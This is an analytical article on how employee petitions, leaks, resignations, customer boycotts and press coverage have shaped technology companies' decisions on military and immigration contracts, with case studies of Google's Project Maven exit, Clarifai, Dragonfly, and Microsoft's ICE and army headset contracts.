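# What has changed technology companies' decisions on military and surveillance contracts

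## What counts as a lever, and how to tell whether it changed a decision

Technology companies sell cloud computing, image recognition and AI models to armies, intelligence services, police forces and immigration agencies. A *sensitive contract* is any such sale in which the product could be used to kill, detain or surveil people. Since 2018, the companies' employees, directors, shareholders and customers, as well as reporters, have opposed many of these contracts. Some companies have dropped the work or cut it back, while others have signed anyway.

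Google has both given up and gone ahead with military work after employees protested. In 2018, about 4,000 workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web, and Google let the contract run out. In spring 2026, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against a deal to put Gemini, Google's AI model, on the Pentagon's classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google went ahead with the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

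The two outcomes alone don't establish that protest worked once and then stopped working, though that may be what happened. The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures. Google's competitors had already accepted similar terms by then, which gave its managers an argument they lacked in 2018. Something other than the petition may have ended the Maven contract.

### The levers

A *lever* is a means by which people in or around a company try to change its decision. Eight kinds recur:

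- a petition or open letter, which tells managers how many people object and costs each signer fairly little
- refusal to do the work, which slows a project only if the people refusing are hard to replace
- a walkout or sit-in
- resignation
- a leak to the press, which puts a contract that managers had kept quiet in front of outsiders
- pressure from directors, who can question executives and sometimes overrule them
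- a shareholder proposal, meaning a resolution that investors put to the annual meeting (the vote is usually advisory)
- loss of customers or users, through an organised boycott or one by one

Strictly speaking, the internal levers are the ones employees and directors can use: petitions, refusals, walkouts, resignations and boardroom pressure. Shareholders own the company but mostly don't work in it, and customers are outside it. Leaks come from insiders but take effect through the outsiders who respond to them.

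Internal levers are hard to study alone because they often coincide with others. When OpenAI accepted Pentagon terms in early 2026, some of its employees dissented, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman then apologised and said the company would renegotiate parts of the deal, Nolan reports. Anyone who looked only at the staff dissent would credit it with a change that the boycott may have caused.

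Companies and campaigners also disagree about whether a protest comes from inside the company. In December 2023 demonstrators in San Francisco called on Google to leave Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google told KQED, the local public broadcaster, that the organisers "largely don't work at Google". Most of the protesters that evening were outsiders, according to KQED's *Protesting 'Project Nimbus'*, though a few were Google engineers or other staff. By the campaign's count, more than 1,100 Google and Amazon workers had signed its petition.

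### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between *exit* and *voice* gives another way to sort the levers. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). Resigning and cancelling a subscription are exit, while petitions, walkouts and shareholder proposals are voice. Refusing to work on one project while keeping the job is partly exit and partly voice.

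Managers can tell from exit that something is wrong, but they also learn the reason from voice. Hirschman argued that people complain less where leaving is easy, and that more people leave where managers stifle complaint. Loyalty keeps some people in place who would otherwise go. Exit also weakens the cause, because the people who leave first are often the ones who cared most. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality move their children out of a declining public school, which then faces less pressure to improve.

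Hirschman had consumers in mind. Employees are in a weaker position, because a manager can treat a complaint as disloyalty and punish it. How much their voice counts therefore depends a lot on how much their exit would hurt the company. Catherine Fisk, a labour law professor at Berkeley, told KQED in January 2024 that software engineers arguably still had more market power than most American employees. Two years later Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened that power. She added that after Maven Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. If she is right, employees' exit and voice both weakened over the same period.

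A resignation can convey a reason if the person leaving makes it public. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, left over the company's military contracts and said so publicly. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Gagging rules matter to Hirschman's distinction because an engineer bound by them can exit but can't explain why.

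### What US law protects

Private-sector employees who protest against a contract have little protection under US law. They have no general right to refuse the work. Fisk told KQED that unless they have negotiated such a right, they cannot join Google and then decline certain kinds of task. The main federal statute, the National Labor Relations Act, protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", but that roughly means acting to improve their own lot as employees. In July 2026 lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the statute, concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two employees for holding a protest at its headquarters in 2024 (*Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). The protest aimed to make Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli government, to raise awareness of Gaza and to raise money for relief. Its invitation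 linked indirectly to an older petition that included a demand about employees' safety, but the lawyers found that connection too weak for the statute to protect the protest. They also rejected the argument that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances, and eventually employees' pay, citing precedents that the statute does not protect attempts to influence a company's managerial policies or its product. Those precedents probably matter most for sensitive contracts, since a demand to drop one is a demand about managerial policy.

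The email is advice to one regional office, not a ruling by the Board. The Board's 2024 *Home Depot* decision still protects a protest if better working conditions are one of its real objectives, even a minor one, but the agency's General Counsel wants the Board to overturn that decision, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). A lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* says that such cases depend on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently. State law can also protect employees. In California, Fisk thought, an employee who says that American technology companies should not contract with Israel is almost certainly safe from retaliation, while one who accuses the employer of immorality may not be. The court decisions are few and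 mixed. SpaceX workers have lost the federal statute's protection entirely. The NLRB gave up its oversight of the company, according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX*, and its workers are now covered by a railway and airline law without equivalent protections.

### A scale of outcomes

Whether a protest "worked" depends heavily on where one sets the bar. The sociologist William Gamson, in a landmark study of American protest groups before the Second World War, counted a group as successful if it achieved its aims to any degree, even decades later and even if others had pressed for the same reform. Meyer (2000), in *Claiming Credit*, considers this extremely generous. A graded scale avoids having to choose a single bar:

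| Outcome | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Ends the contract before its term is up |
| Non-renewal | Lets the contract run to its end and does not sign another |
| Narrowing | Keeps the contract but removes some services or uses |
| New policy | Changes its rules, leaving the disputed contract as it was |
| Delay | Postpones signing, delivery or the decision itself |
| No change | Carries on as planned |
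| Later reversal | Undoes an earlier concession |

This order is approximate. A new policy can matter more than narrowing if it governs many future sales. A *moratorium*, an announced halt to selling a product to a class of customers, may do this. A new policy can also leave the original grievance unaddressed. Google reportedly reversed course on gagging former staff, but that did not end any military contract.

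Some outcomes may be nearly impossible from the start. Breese writes that the 2021 Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Employees who asked their employer to cancel or narrow the contract were therefore in effect asking it to break the contract.

Narrowing has a different weakness, because the supplier must be able to see what the customer does. Google employees argued in the 2026 letter that the company would be unable to do this on classified networks cut off from the internet. They concluded that rejecting all classified work was the only guarantee against harmful uses, according to The Next Web.

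To tell whether a decision was later reversed, a researcher has to check the same company again some years later. After Maven, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan notes that it removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025. An observer in 2019 would have recorded both the non-renewal of Maven and the new policy, but only the non-renewal would still stand.

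### Tests of attribution

Even a clear outcome leaves open what caused it. Statistical studies can estimate the average effect of many protests, but they can't explain one company's decision. For single cases political scientists use *process tracing*, which means looking within the case for pieces of evidence that would discriminate between explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence into four tests:

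- A hypothesis that fails a *hoop test* is out, but passing only keeps it alive.
- Passing a *smoking-gun test* confirms the hypothesis, while failing merely weakens it somewhat.
- *Straw-in-the-wind* evidence shifts the balance slightly either way.
- A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

Collier warns against treating the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer Bayesian work that treats them as matters of degree. If $H$ is the hypothesis that pressure changed the decision and $E$ is a piece of evidence, the weight of $E$ is the ratio $P(E \mid H) / P(E \mid \text{not } H)$, which multiplies the prior odds on $H$. In a hoop test, $P(E \mid H)$ is close to 1, so failing to find $E$ is very damaging to $H$. In a smoking-gun test, $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$ is close to 0, so finding $E$ strongly supports $H$.

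Pressure that began after a company made a decision can't have caused it. The company may have decided well before the announcement, so the date of the decision is the one that matters. Passing this hoop test shows little, because many other things also happened before any given decision.

A company's stated reason is usually weak evidence of whether pressure changed its decision, because managers have reason to deny that it did. Meyer argues that people are more likely to mobilise again when the accepted story is that a movement had influence, and less likely when the story is that institutions do as they please. He was writing about political movements, but the same reasoning seems to apply to companies. An executive who admits that a petition ended one contract encourages a petition against the next, and may worry government customers as well. Suppose a company would deny that pressure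 changed its decision 90% of the time when it had, and 100% of the time when it hadn't. A denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which barely changes the odds that pressure worked. An admission would be much stronger evidence, because it goes against the company's interest.

Campaigners have the opposite incentive. At the December 2023 demonstration against Nimbus, the Google engineer Valerie Kuan told KQED that workers had organised against Maven and "managed to get it canceled". She was using a past victory to encourage a new campaign, much as Meyer would predict, and she overstated the outcome, since Google had declined to renew the contract rather than cancelled it. But campaigners don't always overclaim. Meyer cites interviews in which activists against US intervention in Central America were "mercilessly self-critical" about a campaign that probably did influence policy,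 so an organiser's verdict of failure needs checking too.

Internal documents and insiders' accounts come closest to proving that a lever changed a decision, particularly if they were written before the dispute became public. But insiders can have personal motives for slanting their accounts, and few of them know everything that went into the decision.

Any evidence must then be weighed against other explanations. The contract may have been small or unprofitable, the company may have lacked the staff for it, or lawyers may have found a risk. Pressure may also have contributed, since a petition can tip a decision that was already close on commercial grounds. Meyer describes a harder problem, in which the same conditions produce both the protest and the policy change. For instance, a news report about how an army uses a product can alarm the supplier's engineers and its lawyers at the same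 time.

Durability and substitution mainly measure how much a decision mattered. Durability can also be evidence of cause, because a concession that lapses once the pressure fades quite possibly depended on that pressure (though the market or the government may have changed in the meantime). *Substitution* means that another supplier takes over the work. According to The Next Web, the data-analysis company Palantir took over Maven after Google left, so the protest may have changed what Google did without stopping the Pentagon from getting the technology.

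A smaller Google decision from 2026 shows how these tests can give different answers. On February 11 the company told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its submission had been among the successful ones. Google's official reason was a lack of resourcing, The Next Web reports. But reporters had seen records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The timing fits an ethical explanation, and internal records generally deserve more weight than an official reason. Still, a review can be routine, and this one doesn't show that employees' objections prompted it or that its findings settled the matter. Google may also have been short of engineers. The records make ethical concern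 a likelier part of the explanation than Google's public account suggests, but they don't establish whether staff pressure played a role.

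## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, 2017 to 2019

Outsiders know much more about Google's exit from Project Maven than about its exit from the drone-swarm contest, because employees leaked emails and talked to reporters during the Maven dispute.

### What Google built and what it expected to earn

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Maven in April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so Work wanted algorithms to detect and classify objects in the footage and alert an analyst, starting with the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team initially focused on 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, and its chief, Colonel Drew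 Cukor, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. Cukor said AI would not select targets in combat any time soon. He also said that people and computers together would make weapon systems better at detecting objects, which may help explain why Google's staff and managers disagreed about whether this was weapons work. By December 2017 the military was using Maven software against ISIS, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported.

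Google described its role modestly. Gizmodo's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, March 2018) reports the company's statement that it was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to recognise objects in unclassified images. Google said the software flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". The digital rights group EFF suspected that Google was also lending the Pentagon its engineers and expertise. An internal timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) supports that suspicion. In October 2017 a Google Cloud team visited an Air Force drone base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and Google's engineers kept refining it with the military, including its user interface. The core functions were detection,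 classification and limited tracking, and the team was considering harder uses. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, the algorithms didn't select targets or order strikes, but helped analysts narrow down potential targets.

Google signed the contract in September 2017 through the Virginia contractor ECS Federal. Aileen Black, who worked in Google's defence sales team, told colleagues by email that the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept reported the $250 million as revenue for Google, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* gives total funding of $221 million for fiscal 2020 and a request for $250 million the year after, which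 fits the budget reading.

Maven was worth more to Google than $15 million. Black described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

In the same emails, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that any hint of AI weapons would be "red meat to the media". Black thought the deal would eventually become public and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms. Google kept the deal quiet, and the contract prevented press releases unless both sides agreed.

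### From private objections to a public dispute

An organiser using the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that some employees objected as soon as Google had signed the contract. They came from several parts of the company, including the cloud division and DeepMind, and first raised their concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. Kim said the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed them. By January 2018, at least a dozen teams knew about Maven, and the project was going ahead at full speed.

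Early in 2018 a group of engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from the others on a network. Agencies that handle classified data often want one. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, then postponed the feature, while another said that the engineers got its scope reduced (BNN Bloomberg, *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*, 2018). The feature wasn't very hard to build, so Google could have given the work to someone else. The engineers' influence therefore probably came from their standing in the company and the example they set. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the larger protests.

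Most staff outside the cloud division first heard of Maven in February, five months after Google signed the contract. Engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, and Gizmodo made the contract public in March. Employees then circulated an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. By Kim's account, it had about a hundred signatures after the first evening and a thousand within a day. At an all-hands meeting that day, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid this sort of work asked what voice staff had besides the question session. Co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question was their voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought Brin was right about other companies, but said the remark "really paid us dividends". Another 500 or 600 people signed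 that day and about a thousand the next.

By early April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The signers demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In the full text, published in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, they also warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

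Managers responded with meetings and a partial concession. Fortune (2018), citing the trade publication Defense One, reported that Greene apologised at a town hall in April for having signed the contract before Google had ethical guidelines, and promised to take on no more such work until it did. Kim said managers had presented Maven to staff as a one-off, but Defense One also quoted a senior defence official who called it a "pathfinder" for further work. Google then held three two-hour meetings, for its American, European and Asian offices, which any employee could join. Kim said managers seemed to hope some staff would defend the project, and that nobody did.

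Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that about a dozen employees had resigned by mid-May. Their grievances also included Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and concerns about diversity, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. The same month, more than 90 academics backed the protesters in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* from ICRAC, a committee of researchers who campaign for arms control in robotics. The employees' letter eventually passed 4,000 signatures, or roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff. Tarnoff's introduction gives nearly 5,000 signatures and "dozens" of resignations, but press reports from the time don't support that many resignations.

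On 31 May The Intercept published Black's and Li's emails. The next day Greene told cloud staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" and that the contract would run out in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The decision surprised Kim, who had seen some colleagues losing heart. Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. A day later Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million contract value she had given them was wrong. She wrote that she hadn't corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and led to more press coverage.

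### Why Google let the contract lapse

Staff pressure clearly came before the announcement, so that explanation passes the hoop test. The date of Google's decision is less certain. Google had been drafting principles since April and published them within a week of Greene's announcement, so it had quite possibly decided about Maven before The Intercept's story appeared. If so, the leaked emails at most brought the announcement forward, although managers knew at least a little before publication that reporters had them.

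Greene's own explanation is the most direct evidence that the backlash changed Google's decision. According to Gizmodo, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she told staff that Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives usually have reason to deny that a backlash swayed them, but she was speaking to employees she wanted to placate, which gave her a motive to credit them. Suppose, as a guess, that an executive in her position would say this half the time if the backlash had changed the decision and a tenth of the time if it hadn't. Her remark would then multiply the odds that the backlash mattered by five, which is substantial but not conclusive.

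Michael Brown, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, also blamed the protesters for Google's withdrawal. According to Fortune (2021), he told a security conference that year that well-organised protesters had "caught flat-footed" managers who did not fully support their agenda. He disliked the result and had no reason to flatter the protesters, but he was observing from outside the company.

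Greene's "backlash" could mean angry employees or bad press, which are hard to separate because employees gave reporters much of their material and each new story gave the protesters more support. Employees objected privately for months, and managers carried on. Executives also expected hostile coverage in September 2017 and went ahead anyway. So neither private dissent nor the prospect of bad publicity was enough to make Google withdraw. By spring 2018, thousands of people were objecting openly and reporters were covering it every week. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion by its staff, which suggests that managers cared most about the employees. The press probably mattered mainly because it made the protest larger and showed that managers had played the project down.

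Google may also have feared losing AI researchers, who were scarce. The letter's signers raised this concern, and Kim believed that the academics' letter put heavy pressure on Li, who was also a Stanford professor. But a dozen resignations in a workforce of around 80,000 would matter only if those people were hard to replace or many more were about to follow. In the emails that The Intercept quoted, executives worried about Google's image and didn't discuss recruitment. This evidence is too weak to confirm or rule out that fear of losing researchers influenced Google's decision.

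The contract's low revenue probably made it easier for Google to concede, but it was probably not the reason Google did so. The company could easily give up $15 million over 18 months, but it had wanted Maven for the certification and the larger contracts that might follow, and leaving put those at risk. Non-renewal was also a smaller concession than the cancellation employees had demanded, because it let Google keep its existing agreement for nine more months.

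Overall, staff pressure very likely changed this decision, with press exposure as a necessary amplifier.

### The AI Principles and JEDI

The employees' second demand produced a narrower policy than they had asked for. In its principles, Google ruled out four kinds of AI application:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it)
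- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of international norms
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised human rights or international law

Google added that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The signers had asked for a ban on Google or its contractors building any warfare technology.

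These rules might have allowed Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage isn't obviously a technology whose principal purpose is injury, and Google had always insisted that the software's uses were non-offensive. The rules' effect therefore depended largely on how Google's internal reviewers interpreted them. Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in 2025.

The principles came up again in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* said that Google "couldn't be assured" the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. The certifications were a real obstacle, because Google had "Moderate" approval under the federal cloud-security standard, while Amazon and Microsoft had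 the "High" approval needed for more sensitive data. The Group of Nine may have kept Google at the lower approval for longer by delaying the air gap, but they didn't create the problem.

Google also complained that the Pentagon would choose only one supplier. The spokesperson said Google would have offered "a compelling solution for portions" of the work if several suppliers could have won, the trade publication DCD reported. That makes the ethical reason look secondary, because Google was apparently confident that at least some of JEDI would have complied with its principles. In 2021 it pursued part of JEDI's successor while the same principles were still in force. Fortune credited thousands of employees with killing JEDI, but Google gave up only a bid for a contract it would probably have struggled to win.

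### Clarifai, which stayed

Clarifai, an image-recognition start-up, also worked on Maven and kept the work. Amy Liu, an employee on the project, said the contract was worth $7 million for six months, according to BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. On these figures, Clarifai earned more per month from Maven than Google, a far larger company. One former employee called the work a lifeline, though chief executive Matt Zeiler disputed that.

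Clarifai employees used some of the same tactics. In June 2018 Liu filed a complaint with the Defense Department alleging a security breach at the company, and then told *Wired* about the project. Some workers resented that managers hadn't reopened the discussion once the military purpose became clear. Two asked to leave the project. Clarifai said publicly that it had told everyone on the team what the work was and had moved both objectors to other projects.

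In January 2019 another employee, Liz O'Sullivan, wrote to Zeiler to ask whether Clarifai's technology would be used in weapons, according to her account in KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*. She also asked him to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and kill people without a human making the decision. By her account for the ACLU, Zeiler called a company-wide meeting and said he was willing to sell such technology to the US government. She resigned, and Clarifai didn't change course.

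Clarifai's case shows that press exposure, a leak and a resignation don't always change a company's decision. The most visible difference is that Google faced thousands of open objectors. But Clarifai also depended more on the money, and its founder openly supported military work, so the comparison can't establish that the number of objectors alone was decisive. It was also easy for Clarifai to move two objectors to other work, which may have removed the people most likely to organise.

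### Dragonfly

Google faced another internal dispute in 2018 over Dragonfly, a prototype search engine that would have complied with Chinese censorship. Google wasn't selling it to a security agency, so it wasn't strictly a sensitive contract, but it did test the new principles. DCD noted that Dragonfly would probably conflict with several of them, including the one on surveillance.

In December Pichai acknowledged to Congress that Google had experimented with the project, but said it currently had "no plans to launch in China". Google could change those plans later, so his announcement was closer to a delay than a cancellation. As with Maven, staff pressure came before the retreat, but the Center for Public Integrity's account of his testimony includes nothing like Greene's remark about the backlash. Google also faced criticism from outside the company. General Joe Dunford, the chairman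 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had attacked its business in China a month earlier, and Congress was asking questions. Any of these pressures could have made a launch unattractive. Staff pressure may well have contributed to the retreat, but the evidence for this is considerably weaker than it is for Maven.

### Who took over Maven

Maven didn't depend on Google. Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* reports that the leaked emails mention Amazon's cloud division already had some Maven workloads, and that ECS Federal was the main contractor, with several subcontractors under it. Current and former Pentagon officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over Google's work after its announcement. The Intercept (2019) reported that the defence start-up Anduril had a role by March 2019. Palantir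 later took over the project.

Some of the work stayed on Google's servers. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's senior vice president Kent Walker told staff that an unnamed company would replace Google on Maven and run some workloads on Google's basic cloud computing service, without its AI products. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. This was consistent with Greene's promise, since Google no longer supplied image recognition, but not with the wishes of employees who had wanted the company out of drone surveillance altogether. In July 2019 some of them complained about start-ups backed by Gradient Ventures, Google's AI investment fund, one of which was helping the Army analyse battlefield drone data. They told The Intercept (2019) that such work appeared to get round Google's commitment to vet military uses of AI.

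The project grew. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the government, took it over, and in November 2023 it became a programme of record, meaning an established part of the defence budget, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 assault on Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, an article about a new book by Katrina Manson, attributes that pace to AI systems that speed up targeting. The protesters were right to fear that image recognition would contribute to strikes, and Google's withdrawal didn't prevent that.

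### The Pentagon's criticism and the protesters' reply

Defence officials made two main arguments against Google's decision. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said that the military would use AI anyway and that refusing Maven only affected who built it. He thought less capable engineers would build a worse product, which could cause mistakes and put soldiers in danger. Dunford's argument was about loyalty, and he objected to companies that declined to work for the American military while sharing intellectual property in China, which he equated with sharing it with the Chinese military. Other officials called Google "unpatriotic".

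The protesters had already answered Lynch's argument in their letter. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology, and they dismissed the point that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. Kim added the strategic argument that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse. Lynch was right that other companies would take over the work. His claim about quality is harder to judge, and the protesters' moral argument doesn't depend on whether another company would do the work.

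On patriotism, Kim said that Google's workforce was international and that many supporters of the campaign came from places where the American military had been very destructive. In May 2018 *The New York Times* published an opinion piece arguing that Google should keep Maven for national security, but Kim said that even colleagues who didn't want to cancel the contract found it unconvincing. Dunford accused the company of inconsistency, a charge that has little force against employees who opposed both Maven and Dragonfly.

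The protest also had some effect inside the Pentagon. In a memo to about 50 officials on 28 June 2018, the department admitted that it had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". It then gave its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center an initial focus on humanitarian missions and asked an advisory board of technology experts to draw up ethical principles for military AI. Officials had also been discussing whether to tell weapons engineers more clearly that existing policy didn't ban autonomous weapons. The Center for Public Integrity found that the dispute over Maven had halted that discussion, at least temporarily.

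## Immigration enforcement and army headset contracts, 2018 to 2026

Protest spread from Google to other companies, as the organiser Kim had hoped. Within a month of Google's announcement about Maven, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had petitioned against work for US immigration agencies. Maven may have encouraged them, but the immediate cause was the Trump administration's policy of separating migrant children from their parents at the border. Neither Microsoft nor Salesforce gave up its contract.

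### Office software for ICE and the border agency

Microsoft ran cloud services for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports migrants. In June 2018, after a company blog post about the work resurfaced, more than 100 employees signed an open letter to chief executive Satya Nadella. They asked him to cancel the $19.4 million contract and stop working with clients that violate international human rights law, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. Nadella replied in an email to all staff that family separation was "abhorrent", but that Microsoft supplied ICE only with mail, calendar, messaging and document management, as Bach reported in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation* (2018). He kept the contract, and the signers reportedly found his answer inadequate.

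At Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, more than 650 employees asked chief executive Marc Benioff to reconsider a contract with Customs and Border Protection (CBP). That was about 2% of the workforce, compared with roughly 5% at Google. Benioff called family separation immoral but said Salesforce's software had no part in it, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). The company pledged $1 million to help separated families. Benioff's claim was less obviously true than Nadella's, because the CBP work covered tools for managing border activities as well as human resources software, according to David Meyer's *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018).

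In July, more than 20 organisations that used Salesforce, including Greenpeace, also asked Benioff to drop CBP, according to Fight for the Future's *“Drop the contract!” Salesforce customers call on CEO Marc Benioff* (2018). RAICES, a Texas charity that helps migrant families, turned down $250,000 from the company, as Bach reported in *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000 Donation* (2018). Salesforce kept the contract but later set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology. A spokesperson credited this to conversations with employees, according to Maldonado's *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (2019). The office counts as a new policy on the scale of outcomes. It was easy for Salesforce to credit it to employees, since the company hadn't lost a customer by creating it.

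These efforts may have failed because fewer people signed than over Maven, and because the companies were mostly selling products that any large office might buy. Nadella and Benioff could condemn a policy and plausibly say that their software had nothing to do with it, whereas Google's engineers were refining a system for drone analysts.

### The army headset

That second explanation doesn't apply to Microsoft's next dispute. In November 2018 the US Army awarded the company a $479 million contract for prototypes of the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens that overlays digital images on the soldier's view. The Army wanted the headset to increase soldiers' "lethality", so nobody could describe it as office software.

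On 22 February 2019, more than 50 Microsoft employees signed a letter against the army headset contract (O'Brien, *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war*, 2019). They asked Microsoft to cancel it, stop building weapons technology and appoint an independent ethics board. Organisers soon told CNN (2019) they had more than 100 signatures, and the total reached about 250, according to *Nadella: Microsoft will sell war tech to democracies*. Three days after the letter appeared, Nadella publicly refused to drop the contract.

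The small petition failed even though the headset was designed for combat. Its size probably mattered, but Microsoft's managers had also prepared their position better than Google's had. Google had kept its work on Maven quiet until it was exposed, while Microsoft had publicly committed itself to military work four months before the headset letter.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, set out that commitment in October 2018. In extracts published as *Microsoft response* (Smith, 2018), he argued that the people who defend the country should have its best technology. He added that leaving the military market gives a company less chance to influence how the technology is used. Employees who objected could move to another project. He made a similar case about immigration agencies in an interview with Versano and Heath (2018), saying Microsoft would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged.

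Nadella told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies", because their job is to defend people's freedoms. He said the decision was not about "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people in a company". Taken literally, this means no petition could have changed his mind, but it was easy to say when only about a hundred people had signed. It doesn't show how he would have reacted to thousands.

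The signers replied that Microsoft had licensed products to the military before but had never developed weapons. They demanded "a say in how our work is used" and said the company should do more to tell engineers what their software was for. This weakens Smith's offer of a transfer, which only helps people who know what they are building. *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, added that "withhold" was the wrong word because the company was developing new technology for the Army, not just supplying technology it already had.

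That criticism is mostly right, although HoloLens was already a commercial product. Selling a government an existing product requires much less of a company than designing a new one for it. Nadella's argument also can't be as general as it sounds, since he had told staff in 2018 that Microsoft's ethics would guide "any engagement with any government", which implies that the company does sometimes judge what elected governments want. His better point is that a few hundred engineers have no mandate to decide how an army is equipped. The signers could answer that they were only deciding what they would make, and that the Army was free to find another supplier.

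### Why the headset left Microsoft

The Army found another supplier only after the headset had failed. In 2021 it followed the prototypes with a production contract worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to Breaking Defense's *Microsoft announces plan to slide $22 billion IVAS contract over to Anduril*. Soldiers complained of dizziness, nausea and unreliable equipment. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that testers in a 2022 exercise found that soldiers' acceptance of the headset "remains low". The Defense Department's inspector general warned that year that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025).

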